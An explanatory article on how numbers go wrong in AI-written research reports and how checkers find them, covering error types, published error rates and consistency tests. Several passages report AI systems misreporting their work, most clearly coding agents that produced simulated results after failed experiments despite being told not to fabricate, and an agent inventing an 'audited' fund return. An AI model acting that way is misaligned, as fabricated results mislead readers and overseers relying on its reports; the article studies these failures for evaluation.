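# Checking the numbers in long research reports written by AI

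## What can go wrong with a number in an AI-written report?

A deep-research agent is an AI system that plans searches, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. Google, OpenAI and Perplexity have released one since late 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*. People use them for market analysis, due diligence and literature reviews, where much of the content is figures such as sales, market shares, growth rates and sample sizes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried to verify such reports in *DeepFact* and found that a single report can hold hundreds of checkable statements, and that a hard one can take hours to settle. Some of the figures contradict each other, some misstate their source, and some have no source.

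### From question to cited report

In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026) describe one such agent, which their company, Zeta Alpha, builds. It uses several language models with different jobs. An orchestrator splits the user's question into tasks, each with a search query and a note on what to look for. Readers go through the search results in batches of many documents and extract the snippets relevant to the task. An aggregator merges the snippets for each task into a mini-report, dropping duplicates and weak evidence. The orchestrator then checks what is still missing and either issues new tasks or stops. When it stops, a writer turns the mini-reports into one long text with a list of references.

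Every snippet carries an identifier that the system derives from the web address of its source, and the writer converts these identifiers into citations at the end. The identifier points only to a document, not to a sentence or table cell, and doesn't record what a number measured. A figure such as "12%" passes from web page to snippet to mini-report to final text, and a language model writes new words around it at each step. The final text can therefore still cite the page the 12% came from but misstate what it measured.

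Other agents differ in detail. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans, and subagents search in parallel and condense their findings for it, according to the company's description as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In Nomad, a system from the Abu Dhabi company G42 and its partners, the order of the last stages matters for numbers. A model drafts an outline from the collected evidence, writes the title and summary from that outline "rather than from raw evidence", and only then writes the sections, one after another (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026, *Nomad*). A final pass adds missing citations and removes wrong ones.

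A research agent can process a lot of text at low cost. *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's developer documentation, puts a typical task at about 80 searches, 250,000 input tokens (pieces of words) and 60,000 output tokens, for one to three dollars. The more thorough Max version may run up to 160 searches. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes.

Other systems write papers about experiments they run themselves. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts deep-research agents under literature review and puts these systems, which write code, run it and interpret the results, under experiments. One of them, The AI Scientist, produced complete papers for about $15 each. Another, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. A checker can't compare a result in such a paper with an outside web page. The result should come from a results file, so the checker has to find out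 whether the code produced it and whether the code did what the paper describes. Kong and colleagues point out that generated code can run without trouble and still implement the wrong algorithm.

In April, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) announced in *Deep Research Max* that Google's newer agents can also run code. A report drawn from web pages may therefore contain a growth rate that the agent calculated and that appears on none of those pages.

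### The claim around the digits

A numerical claim is a number together with the quantity, population, unit and date it is supposed to describe. For example, "8%" can't be true or false until someone specifies what it is 8% of. Most problems in this subject come from treating the number alone as the claim.

Suppose a survey finds that 8% of Austrian homes with solar panels had a battery at the end of 2023. An agent that writes "8% of Austrian homes have a battery" has copied the number correctly but changed the denominator from homes with panels to all homes. If one home in four has panels, and homes without panels have no batteries, the true share is 2%. Writing "8% of European homes with panels" would get the population wrong, and writing "8% today" in a 2026 report would get the date wrong. A program that only searches the survey for "8%" would pass all three false claims. An agent can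 also get the unit wrong, for example by describing a battery that stores 10 kilowatt-hours as a 10-kilowatt battery. Kilowatt-hours measure an amount of energy, while kilowatts measure the rate at which the battery can deliver it.

Huang and colleagues made a subtler example by altering a sentence in a real AI-written report on antibiotic resistance in farm soil. The report put resistance genes at between 1 per 100,000 and 1 per 1,000 copies of 16S, a gene biologists use to count bacteria, and explained this as about one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells. They changed this to 0.1–0.3% of 16S genes, "or one in every 300 bacterial cells". The change makes the genes look about three times as common, though it reads like a helpful restatement in percent. The original per-cell figure was already high, since one in 1,000 is the top of the range given in the same sentence.

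### Five errors about home batteries

The following passage is invented, with a letter marking each error.

> *Summary.* Some 1.2 million homes now have a battery (c).
>
> *The market.* Sales of home batteries rose from $4.0 billion to $5.0 billion last year, up 20% (a). The three largest makers hold 45%, 35% and 30% of the market (b). Some 1.5 million homes now have a battery (c). Battery prices fell by 12% over the year, according to a survey of installers (d). One fund that invests in the sector returned exactly 30.2% a year (e).

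Error (a) is a miscalculation. A rise from $4.0 billion to $5.0 billion is 25%, not 20%. The AI probably divided the $1.0 billion increase by the later figure instead of the earlier one. But a reader who has only the passage can't be sure that the percentage is wrong. If the 20% came from a good source, sales may have reached only $4.8 billion.

That makes (a) an internal inconsistency as well, meaning that the report contains two or more figures that cannot all be true. The market shares in (b) are a plainer case because they add up to 110%. The excess is too large to be a rounding error, since rounding three shares to whole percentages can change their total by at most 1.5 points. Each share may match its own source, with one source counting revenue, say, and another counting units sold. The inconsistency arises only when the agent presents them as shares of one market.

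In (c), the summary and the body disagree about how many homes have a battery. This could happen in Nomad, which writes the summary before the sections and then edits the sections in its citation pass. Or both counts may have been right at different dates. If 1.2 million was the count a year earlier, it is an outdated number, and the report is wrong to use it with the word "now". A report that gave both figures with their dates would contain no error.

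Error (d) is a misattributed number, which is a real number attached to the wrong quantity, group, date, experiment or source. The installers' survey exists and contains the figure 12%, but that figure is the fall in installation costs. Nothing in the passage looks wrong, and anyone who searches the survey for "12%" will find it.

Huang and colleagues found errors of this sort. One report on language learners said that positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment correlated with engagement at r = 0.798, while negative ones such as anxiety reduced participation. The study behind it gives that correlation for "achievement emotions" as a single construct, and never separated the positive from the negative. Another report said that 75% of American participants in the PILLAR trial preferred an injection to a daily pill for preventing HIV. The press release it cited mentions neither the trial nor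 the 75%. Other studies have reported similar preference rates, so the figure may well be real but attributed to the wrong trial, though the evidence does not settle that.

The fund in (e) is also based on a real case. A deep-research system stated that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years. Such data are not public, so The Decoder concluded that the system had probably made the figure up. The claim is large, since money growing at that rate multiplies about 196-fold in 20 years. The figure may also show false precision, which means giving a number more exactly than the evidence allows, as when "about 1.5 million homes" in a source becomes "1,503,000 homes" in a report. The decimal in 30.2% implies knowledge to a tenth of a percentage point, which the system may not have had.

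A fabricated number is one that the agent invented. A checker usually sees only the finished text, not how the agent produced the number, so most such verdicts should include the word "probably". The checker can establish that a number is not found, either in the cited source or anywhere else they can search, but it may still be behind a paywall or in a table that the search missed. The broader term, unsupported number, covers any number that its stated source does not support, whether misattributed or not found. To reduce the risk of fabrication, Google's documentation for its agent suggests a prompt instruction that if figures for a given year are unavailable, the agent should state this or call them projections "rather than estimating".

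A checker can tell from the report alone that something is wrong in (a), (b) and (c), but not which figure to correct. For (d), the checker needs the survey and has to read the words around the number. For (e), the checker has no source to open.

### Two published lists of errors

Huang and colleagues listed 22 types of error, based on those they found in a pilot study of real reports. They grouped these into mistakes in collecting evidence, analysing it and generalising from it. Most of the 22 can occur in a sentence with no number in it, such as one that claims a cause where the data show only a correlation.

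One of the two entries specifically about quantities is "numeric distortion", which covers misrepresented counts, percentages, means and confidence intervals. Its example is confusing 25% with 0.25 absolute points. These are the same change if a score rises from 1.00 to 1.25, but a rise from 4.00 to 4.25 is a gain of 0.25 points and only about 6%.

"Base-rate neglect" means reporting a large relative gain on a starting value near zero. For example, a 50% gain on a base rate of 0.2% gives a new rate of 0.3%, or one more case in every thousand. This error is hard to catch by checking the figures, because the arithmetic is correct and the source may well contain the words "50% gain". The reader still gets a false idea of the size of the effect.

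The rest of the list fits the home-battery errors only roughly:

| Kind of error | In the passage | Nearest entries in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | (a) | Numeric distortion |
| Internal inconsistency | (a), (b), (c) | Contradiction ignorance |
| Misattributed number | (d) | Semantic/entity swap; mis-sourced evidence |
| Outdated number | possibly (c) | Out-of-date source; temporal misalignment |
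| False precision | (e) | No entry of its own |
| Fabricated number | (e) | Fabricated source |

"Contradiction ignorance", for instance, means presenting conflicting findings without resolving the conflict, such as quoting two studies with opposite trends as if they confirmed each other. Percentages that add up to 110% are a related but different problem.

The other list comes from a team at the electronics company Oppo. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sorts failures into 14 kinds. "Information integration failure" includes factual contradictions that arise when an agent combines several sources or stages of work. "Strategic content fabrication" is the invention of plausible methods, data or cases that imitate scholarly rigour "to create a false impression of credibility". That definition includes a purpose, which readers can't determine from a finished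 report. They can't tell, for example, whether the system produced an unsourced 30.2% to cover a gap or by garbling a figure from a page it read.

### Scoring a checker

Researchers usually score a checker by its precision and recall. Precision, which is unrelated to false precision, is the share of the claims flagged as wrong that really are wrong. Recall is the share of all the wrong claims that the checker flags. If a report has 100 numerical claims, 10 of them wrong, and a checker flags 12 claims, 8 of which really are wrong, its precision is 8 out of 12, or 67%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

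Now suppose a positive verdict means "this number is right". The same checker passed 88 claims, of which 86 were right, so its precision is 98%. It passed 86 of the 90 right numbers, so its recall is 96%. These scores are higher only because the definition of a positive changed, so a published score means little without that definition. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is little help either. This checker's accuracy is 94%, but a checker that passed every number would score 90% without catching any errors.

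Precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose the same checker reads a report with 1,000 claims and 20 errors. If it still catches 80% of the errors and still wrongly flags 4 in every 90 correct numbers, it will raise about 60 flags, of which 16 will be real errors. Its precision falls from 67% to 27%.

Measuring recall requires knowing how many errors a report contains, and nobody knows this for an ordinary report. Researchers therefore plant mistakes on purpose, called seeded errors. If they plant 20 and a checker finds 13 of them, its recall on the planted errors is 65%, regardless of any other errors in the text.

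The soil sentence above was a seeded error. Huang and colleagues took real sentences from AI-written reports, altered them according to their list, and confirmed by hand that each change had introduced an error. They then hid the altered sentences among the claims that their expert annotators were checking. In another case, they swapped the two papers credited with the findings without changing the findings themselves. They also mixed in some claims that they had checked and found to be supported by the cited source. The hidden items made up a quarter of each batch, with four false claims for every true one. This share of errors is far higher than in the 100-claim example, so the same imaginary checker, with the same habits, would reach a precision of about 99% on the hidden items.

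Seeded errors also test a checker only on the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. A program that recalculates every growth rate would catch every planted error like (a) but miss every error like (d).

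## How often are the numbers wrong?

The error rate depends on what researchers count. Some sort failures into types and give each type's share of the total. Others count the claims that a cited source doesn't support, the numbers they can't trace to a source, or the whole papers that fail an inspection. For models released in 2026, published figures range from about 1% (numbers with the wrong digits) to 84% (papers that fail inspection). Both can be true because a paper can fail over a few bad numbers. Several of the best-known rates describe systems from 2025.

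### Invented content as a share of failures

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the Oppo paper that lists 14 types of failure, also tallies them. "Strategic content fabrication" makes up 18.95% of all failures, more than any other type. The team drew up the list from about 1,000 reports. The agents date from 2025 and include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, two OpenAI research models, Perplexity's agent, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and several open-source systems. The team named its set of 100 research tasks FINDER and its list of failure types DEFT.

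Nearly a fifth of the failures were invented content. Because this is a share of failures rather than of claims, readers can't use it to work out how many of a report's figures are false. Some of the invented content isn't numerical, and the other failures include misread requests, shallow analysis, repetition and bad formatting, which need not involve a wrong number. The share can also rise even if the agents invent no more than before. If the team had counted 1,000 failures, 190 of them inventions, and developers then fixed half of the other 810, inventions would rise from 19% to 32% of failures.

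Kimi K2 gave the annual return of 30.2% when asked for a commentary of about 1,500 words on three investors, backed by authoritative data. It credited the return to the family fund of one of them, Duan Yongping, and described it as audited. In the same text, it explained his purchase of Apple shares with a model in which 350 million "high-net-worth Chinese individuals" each spend $1,000 on smartphones every 30 months. 350 million people would be about a quarter of China's population.

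Some of the tasks in FINDER make fabrication more likely. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, as well as simulations and case studies of at least 15 companies. An agent that can't interview anyone has to admit it or make the interviews up, so agents probably fabricate more on FINDER than they would if asked for an ordinary market summary.

Language models did much of the sorting. Four human experts checked how one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted failures in reports from two of the systems. The experts and the model agreed well on whether a failure lay in reasoning, retrieval or writing. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.82 for one system and 0.85 for the other. But the check covered only these three broad groups, and the 18.95% figure is for one of the 14 finer types.

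### Claims that the cited source doesn't support

A rate per claim is more useful to someone reading a report. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase, 2026) counted numerical claims separately from descriptive ones. Four AI agents from 2025 wrote investment reports on 25 large US companies, and GPT-5 split each report into single claims. An LLM verifier, which is a language model that judges whether given evidence supports a claim, then compared each claim with the page it cited.

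| Agent | Numerical claims per report | Numerical claims supported | Descriptive claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18.7 | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity | 20.6 | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini | 22.3 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 15.7 | 50.2% | 61.9% |

For every agent, the sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones, by 4.5 to 15 percentage points. OpenAI's agent, the best of the four, averaged almost three unsupported numerical claims per report, and xAI's Grok averaged almost eight.

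Some of these figures were right. Between 3% and 13% of each agent's claims, numerical or not, cited a page that the verifier couldn't open or that was too general or changeable to confirm or refute the claim. The verifier may also have judged a growth rate unsupported when an agent had correctly calculated it from two figures on the page. And the verdicts all come from language models, which also make mistakes.

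For Nomad, Jia and colleagues use a narrower measure, "numeric groundedness," which is whether the number itself appears in the sources cited near it.

A stricter definition of a bad citation can double the measured rate. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) evaluated agents that answer open questions in biomedicine, with Claude Opus as the judge. Of 4,545 citations to publications, 13.0% pointed to the wrong paper. For 231 citations to clinical-trial registrations, the share was 20.3%. Those counts leave out another 28.1% of the citations, in which the source only partly supported the claim. Some of these sources studied a different population or found an effect in the opposite direction. Counting those cases as failures would raise the overall rate to about 25%. For example, a drug's success rate cited from a trial in the wrong population would be an unsupported number, but the 13.0% excludes it.

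### Numbers traced back to company filings

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count for recent models. Published in October, it tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about US company filings. Each model searched a fixed collection of 2,163 documents and wrote a short report with citations. A program then ran up to three checks on each number: whether the digits and arithmetic matched the source, whether the number belonged to the company, item, date and unit given in the report, and whether the cited filing supported both the value and that description.

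| Model | Numbers scored | Wrong digits or arithmetic | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 1.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 4.8% | 22.0% |

The models rarely miscopied numbers. Most of the failures were numbers that matched the source but described something other than what the question asked for. For example, when asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing gives that figure for one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

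The error rate depended heavily on the type of question. Claude attached 1.8% of its numbers to the wrong thing on questions about ordinary financial statements, and 18.2% on questions about investors' shareholdings. The shareholding questions contain deliberate traps. For example, filings give values in thousands of dollars before January 3, 2023, and in dollars afterwards. The same models would have had a lower overall error rate on a set with fewer shareholding questions.

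The scoring program was a bigger source of doubt. An early version counted only 70.8% of Claude's numbers as belonging to the thing they were supposed to describe. The researchers then fixed 18 kinds of fault in the program, such as mishandling dates in an unexpected format, and the share rose to 93.8% with no change to Claude's answers.

After those repairs, a financial analyst checked 360 of the scored numbers against the filings. Weighted to represent all three models, the analyst's verdicts gave an error rate of 12.0%, compared with 9.4% from the program, so the published rates are probably a little low. The rates also depend on which items each model answered. Claude and GPT gave no figure for about one in six of the requested items, compared with one in thirty for DeepSeek, and a model that leaves out doubtful figures has fewer chances to be wrong. None of the three had access to the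 web, so the rates don't apply directly to reports that draw on dozens of websites.

As with *NumTrace*, the first automatic count in *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) was far too high. The paper tested, among other things, short statistical texts that a language model wrote about clinical trials. An automatic screen flagged 213 texts for numbers that didn't match the evidence. The researchers read these texts and found that most of the mismatches were harmless, but 47 texts contained statistical results with no support. That was 5.9% of all the texts, compared with the about 27% that the screen flagged.

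### Papers that fail an inspection

The highest rates are for AI systems that run experiments and write them up. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, reported that coding agents "frequently (e.g., in 80% of the cases)" produced fabricated or invalid results. Their benchmark has 201 machine learning research tasks, but they ran the experiments on only ten hand-picked ones. The agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a model from early 2025), reported results from made-up or placeholder data in eight of the ten. With so few tasks, the result is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

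The evidence for the eight cases is better than the sample size suggests. Two language models acted as judges and could read the agent's code and logs, which showed that when an experiment crashed, the agent often generated simulated results and carried on, even when explicitly told not to fabricate results. Human reviewers, who mostly read the finished papers, caught fewer cases. One noticed that the paper gave a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score close to 0.5. In a separate exercise, human annotators checked the judges' evidence on ten papers from each of two systems and confirmed faked results in more than half of each set. They checked only what the judges had flagged, so they could have missed anything the judges overlooked.

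*Into the Unknown* (2026) repeats this kind of count with newer models. Nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open research problems, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and a language model inspected all 135 papers for integrity. It failed 114 of them, or 84%. Six agents had every paper fail, while one had only four fail. Papers by Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity criteria and papers by Claude Fable 5 met 66.5%, but no paper by either model met all of them. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, which is unlikely at those rates. For example, a paper with a 66.5% chance of meeting each of ten independent criteria would meet all ten less than 2% of the time.

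Some of the criteria behind the 84% figure concern the code, so it isn't the share of papers with a wrong number either. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published verdicts and found that most failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. They also labelled a sample of numbers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run.

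They then had a second language model, from a different company, inspect 30 of the papers under the same official instructions. It passed twice as many as the first judge had. The judges in *MLR-Bench* disagreed even about which system was better. On a ten-point scale for soundness, Gemini gave a system called AI Scientist V2 an average of 5.0 and the benchmark's own agent 2.0, while Claude gave them 2.4 and 5.6.

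### The rates side by side

| What the researchers counted | Study | Systems | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, by type | *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* | 2025 agents | Language models, with experts on samples | 19% of failures were invented content |
| Numerical claims with a citation | Haque and colleagues | Four 2025 agents | Language models | 15% to 50% unsupported |
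| Numbers from company filings | Zhu and colleagues | Three 2026 models | A program, with an analyst on a sample | 7% to 22% failed a check |
| Short texts about clinical trials | *Provenance Before Prose* | A language model writing freely | A program, then people | 5.9% had unsupported results |
| Research tasks with experiments | Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Language models | 8 of 10 had invalid results |
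| Whole research papers | *Into the Unknown* | Nine agents, including 2026 models | One language model | 114 of 135 failed |

The drop in the table's unsupported share, from 15% at best in the 2025 investment reports to 7% in the 2026 test on filings, may not reflect progress. The 2025 agents searched the open web, while the 2026 models searched a closed collection. The tests also used different kinds of judge and had no systems in common.

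The software company Vectara gives old and new models the same test, and the results show little sign of steady improvement. Each model summarises a document it is given, and Vectara measures how often the summary adds something the document doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on October 22, 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 12.1%, while its older Gemini 2.5 Pro had 7.0%. The test covers all unsupported content, not only numbers, and summarising one document is a much smaller job than writing a research report. Still, a reader can't assume that an error rate measured in 2025 has fallen just because models have become more capable.

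### Why length matters

Even with a low error rate per number, very few long reports are free of errors. Suppose a report contains 150 numbers and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The expected number of errors is 150 × 0.03, or 4.5. The chance that all 150 are right is 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 1%.

| Chance that a figure is wrong | Expected errors in 150 figures | Chance of no error in 20 figures | Chance of no error in 150 figures |
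|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 82% | 22% |
| 3% | 4.5 | 54% | 1% |
| 7% | 10.5 | 23% | about 1 in 50,000 |

By the same calculation, a report has an even chance of getting all 150 figures right only if the error rate is no higher than about one in 217. For a 95% chance, the limit is about one in 2,900. None of the error rates in the studies above is close to that low.

A careful system might plausibly get about 3% of its claims wrong. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answers medical questions from official guidelines and checks its claims with an automatic verifier. An expert reviewed 100 of the claims that had passed, without knowing the verifier's verdicts. The researchers estimated that 3.2% of the accepted claims were wrong, with a range of 0.7% to 6.7%. None of the five errors the expert found was an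 invention, and three were slightly wrong limits. Two answers set a threshold for fast heart rhythms at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another gave a target range for blood pressure that left out 130, which the guideline includes.

The calculation relies on a weak assumption, that errors are independent. An agent that misreads the units of one table may get every figure from that table wrong. At the same error rate, clustering errors like this leaves more reports with none. If the 150 figures came in 50 groups of three, and each group was either all right or all wrong, the expected number of errors would still be 4.5, but the chance of a report with no errors would rise from 1% to 22%. In the most extreme case, 3% of reports would have every figure wrong and the rest would have no errors.

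In a small test on real reports, the corrections were not concentrated in a few reports. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 reports that an AI system had written about start-ups for venture-capital investors. The sources fully supported 84.2% of the claims and at least partly supported 93.3%. Even so, 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, although they averaged only 12 cited claims each. The reviewers made 29 corrections in all. If these had been distributed at random, 15 or 16 reports would have needed one, close to the actual 14. Most of the corrections toned down or removed a claim, but six added an important issue that the report had left out, so not all 29 fixed errors in the text.

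The expected number of errors also doesn't measure how much each one matters. A reader might not care if the report gives a start-up 41 employees instead of 43, but would care a great deal if it mistakenly gave the start-up's revenue in thousands instead of millions.

### How do human authors compare?

People publish wrong numbers too. In psychology, a program called statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics in the same paper. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the program has tested some 250,000 of these values, and about one paper in two had a mismatch.

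The finding that half of all papers contain an error is a rate per paper, so it should be compared with the 84%, not the 3%. The length calculation can roughly convert it to a rate per number. If every paper had 20 p-values and the errors were independent, an error rate of 3.4% per p-value would leave about half of the papers with at least one error. On those assumptions, the psychologists' error rate per number was about the same as the cardiology system's.

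The comparison is limited. Statcheck can detect a p-value that doesn't fit the statistics printed next to it, but not a correct p-value attached to the wrong group of patients. In the test on company filings, most of the errors were in attribution. The psychologists were also reporting their own data, whereas a deep-research agent mostly repeats figures that other people published. An AI-written report could therefore misstate a tenth of its sources even if its arithmetic were consistent.

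Haque and colleagues compared forecasts for the same companies by four AI agents and by professional analysts at one firm. The analysts' revenue forecasts were off by about 11% on average, and the agents' by 19% to 25%. The agents did better on free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), where they were off by 10% to 19% and the analysts by 52%. Across all the measures, the analysts' average error was 17.1% and the best agent's was 17.5%. The agents wrote their reports after the fact, sometimes when the real results were already public, but were instructed to use only earlier sources. A forecast can also be badly wrong without any mistake in the report, so these percentages don't measure how often reports misquote figures.

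## Can software find figures that contradict each other?

A program can find some wrong numbers without opening the sources if the report contains figures that depend on each other, such as a total and its parts, or the same count given twice. It can redo the arithmetic, match quantities that appear more than once, and compare the text with the report's tables and charts. In the home-battery passage, these checks can catch only errors (a), (b) and (c).

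### Three checks on the battery passage

For (a), the program recalculates the growth in sales and gets 25%, but the report says 20%. The program should allow for rounding before it flags an error. "$4.0 billion" can stand for anything from 3.95 to 4.05, and "$5.0 billion" for anything from 4.95 to 5.05, so the true growth is between 22.2% and 27.8%. The reported 20% can stand for at most 20.5%, which is below that range, so the three figures can't all be right.

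The same allowance for rounding sometimes makes the check useless. If a count rises from 1.2 million to 1.3 million, both rounded, the true growth could be anywhere from 0% to 17%, so the program would have to accept almost any growth rate the agent wrote.

For (b), the program adds 45%, 35% and 30% and gets 110%. It is harder to know what the total should be. The shares of the three largest makers can add up to less than 100%, since smaller makers may hold the rest, so the program should flag only a total above 100%. But if 45% of buyers wanted lower bills, 35% wanted backup power and 30% wanted to cut emissions, a total of 110% would be fine, because a buyer can have more than one reason.

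For (c), the program has to detect that two sentences describe the same quantity. It can record each figure's quantity, population, unit and date, then look for records that differ only in the number. Both sentences count homes that "now have a battery", so 1.2 million and 1.5 million contradict each other. This case is easy because the wording is identical. A real report might say "installed base" on one page and "households with storage" on another. A program that matches loosely enough to connect those terms might also match homes that have a battery with homes that bought one this year. A report with 150 figures contains 11,175 possible pairs, so a program that wrongly matched one pair in a thousand would produce about 11 bad matches, most of them false alarms.

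The program can compare the text with a table in the same way, using the row and column headings as the description. Charts are harder to check. If the agent drew the chart with code, the program can read the plotted values from the code or its data file. If the report contains only a picture, a model has to estimate the height of each bar.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found contradictions like (c) in investment reports. It tested agents on 94 tasks from seven companies, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In one example, the total addressable market (all the sales a product could in theory reach) is $50 billion in the executive summary and $80 billion in the market analysis. In another, the market a company can realistically win is larger than the market it can serve, although the first is part of the second. Each paragraph is plausible by itself, and the conflict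 appears only when someone reads the whole document.

A program could catch the second example with a simple rule that a part can't exceed the whole. The first needs more care, because $50 billion might be this year's market and $80 billion a forecast for 2030.

### Household groups that add up to 106%

Some contradictions appear only when someone calculates a figure that the report leaves out. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) analysed an AI-written report that divides China's households into nine strata by income and wealth. The first three columns below come from that report, and the last converts its figures to shares of all households.

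| Stratum | Share given | Households given | Share of 320 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (upper middle class) | 1% | 3.2 million | 1% |
| 3 (ordinary middle class) | 10% | 32 million | 10% |
| 4 ("xiaokang", or moderately well-off) | 45% | 144 million | 45% |
| 5 (subsistence) | "the lower half of 75%" | 80 million | 25% |
| 6 to 9 (basic survival) | about 25% | none | 25% |
| Total | | | 106% |

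If 3.2 million households are 1% of the total, there must be 320 million in all. The figures for strata 3 and 4 give the same total. The 80 million households in stratum 5 are therefore 25%, and the listed groups add up to 106%, or about 19 million households too many, even without stratum 1, the richest, which also has a share in the report.

A simple program could easily mishandle this case. Adding up every printed percentage (1, 10, 45, 75 and 25) would give 156% and raise an alarm for the wrong reason. Skipping the puzzling 75% would give 81%, which might raise no alarm. Taking the phrase literally doesn't help either, since half of 75% is 37.5%, or 120 million households rather than 80 million. The program has to work out the total number of households from one row and apply it to another.

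Zhao and colleagues attribute the contradiction to unclear groups. It is never clear in the report whether the groups overlap or what the 75% is a share of. They recommend defining the groups, using one denominator throughout and including a check that the shares add up to 100%. An agent could run that check before publishing, but it would still have to find out which figure to change.

People also disagree about consistency. Zhao and colleagues asked trained annotators, three for each pair of AI-written reports, which report was better on eight aspects of its logic. Even with guidance tailored to each pair, their agreement on internal consistency was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On the other seven aspects it was between 0.68 and 0.78. The annotators weren't checking particular sums, so the low figure doesn't measure how well people check arithmetic. They may have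 noticed different contradictions, or disagreed about which ones mattered. In either case, human ratings of consistency are an unreliable standard for testing a program.

### Statcheck and GRIM

Psychologists were using software to check published papers long before deep-research agents existed. One program, Statcheck, found inconsistencies in about half of the psychology papers it processed. It relies on papers usually reporting results in a standard format, with a test statistic (a measure of how far the data depart from what chance would produce) next to the p-value that follows from it. The program can then check one against the other.

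Suppose a paper reports z = 1.80, p = .04. In a two-sided test, which counts departures from chance in either direction, a z of 1.80 gives a p-value of 0.072, so the reported figures would contradict each other. The mistake would matter because researchers commonly call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05, and the correct value would be above that threshold. But if the test was one-sided, which counts departures in one direction only, the p-value is half as large, 0.036, which rounds to .04. The paper would then be right, and a program that assumed a two-sided test would raise a false alarm.

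Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a test called GRIM that can check an average using only the number of people who answered. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number, their answers must add up to a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 1/20, or 0.05. An average of 3.47 is impossible because the answers would have to add up to 69.4.

GRIM can raise false alarms too. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the average is over 19 answers, and a total of 66 gives an average that rounds to the 3.47 that seemed impossible. The test also becomes less useful in larger groups. With 100 people or more, every average with two decimal places is possible.

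The same reasoning works for percentages of small groups, which are common in market research. "37% of the 12 firms surveyed" can't be right, since 4 of 12 is 33% and 5 of 12 is 42%.

Statcheck can find the numbers it checks with a fixed search pattern because psychologists write their results in a standard format. But a deep-research report may give a total in a sentence, its parts in a table and a growth rate three pages later. Newer checkers use language models to identify which figures belong together and ordinary code to do the arithmetic.

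### A checker that combines models and code

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe Skepthical, an AI reviewer they built for scientific papers. It has separate modules for numbers, mathematics, citations and general problems. In the numerics module, two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, first read the paper independently, and each lists numerical statements to check. For every statement, the model quotes at least eight consecutive words that include the number, copies the number exactly as printed, and chooses one of eleven kinds of check. The kinds of check include totals of table rows and columns, percentages that should add up to 100, ratios, differences, constants that recur through the paper, and agreement between the abstract and the body.

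A short program compares the two lists. It keeps a statement only if both models gave the same passage, the same number and the same kind of check, and moves everything else to a list of unverified items.

Then a third model, GPT-4.1, re-reads each quoted passage and reports the number printed there. It gets the passage and the kind of check but not the number that the first two models gave, because a model that saw that number might simply agree with it. If the numbers differ, the module drops the statement. This step is meant to remove figures that the first two models misread or invented.

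The arithmetic comes next and doesn't involve a language model. Each of the eleven kinds of check has its own fixed Python function. For a table total, the function adds up the row and compares the result with the printed total. If they differ, a fixed rule grades the error by its size and type.

Some errors don't fit any of the eleven functions, so GPT-5.5 then reads the whole paper again, along with the results so far. It looks for quantities given different values in distant parts of the paper, and for errors missing from both lists. The module labels these findings as not mechanically verified and discards any whose supporting quotation doesn't appear in the paper.

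In the battery passage, the fixed functions could catch the 110% in (b) and the two counts in (c) if both models had listed them. There is no separate function for growth rates, so the module would have to treat (a) as a ratio or a percentage, or leave it for the final reading.

### How many planted errors it found

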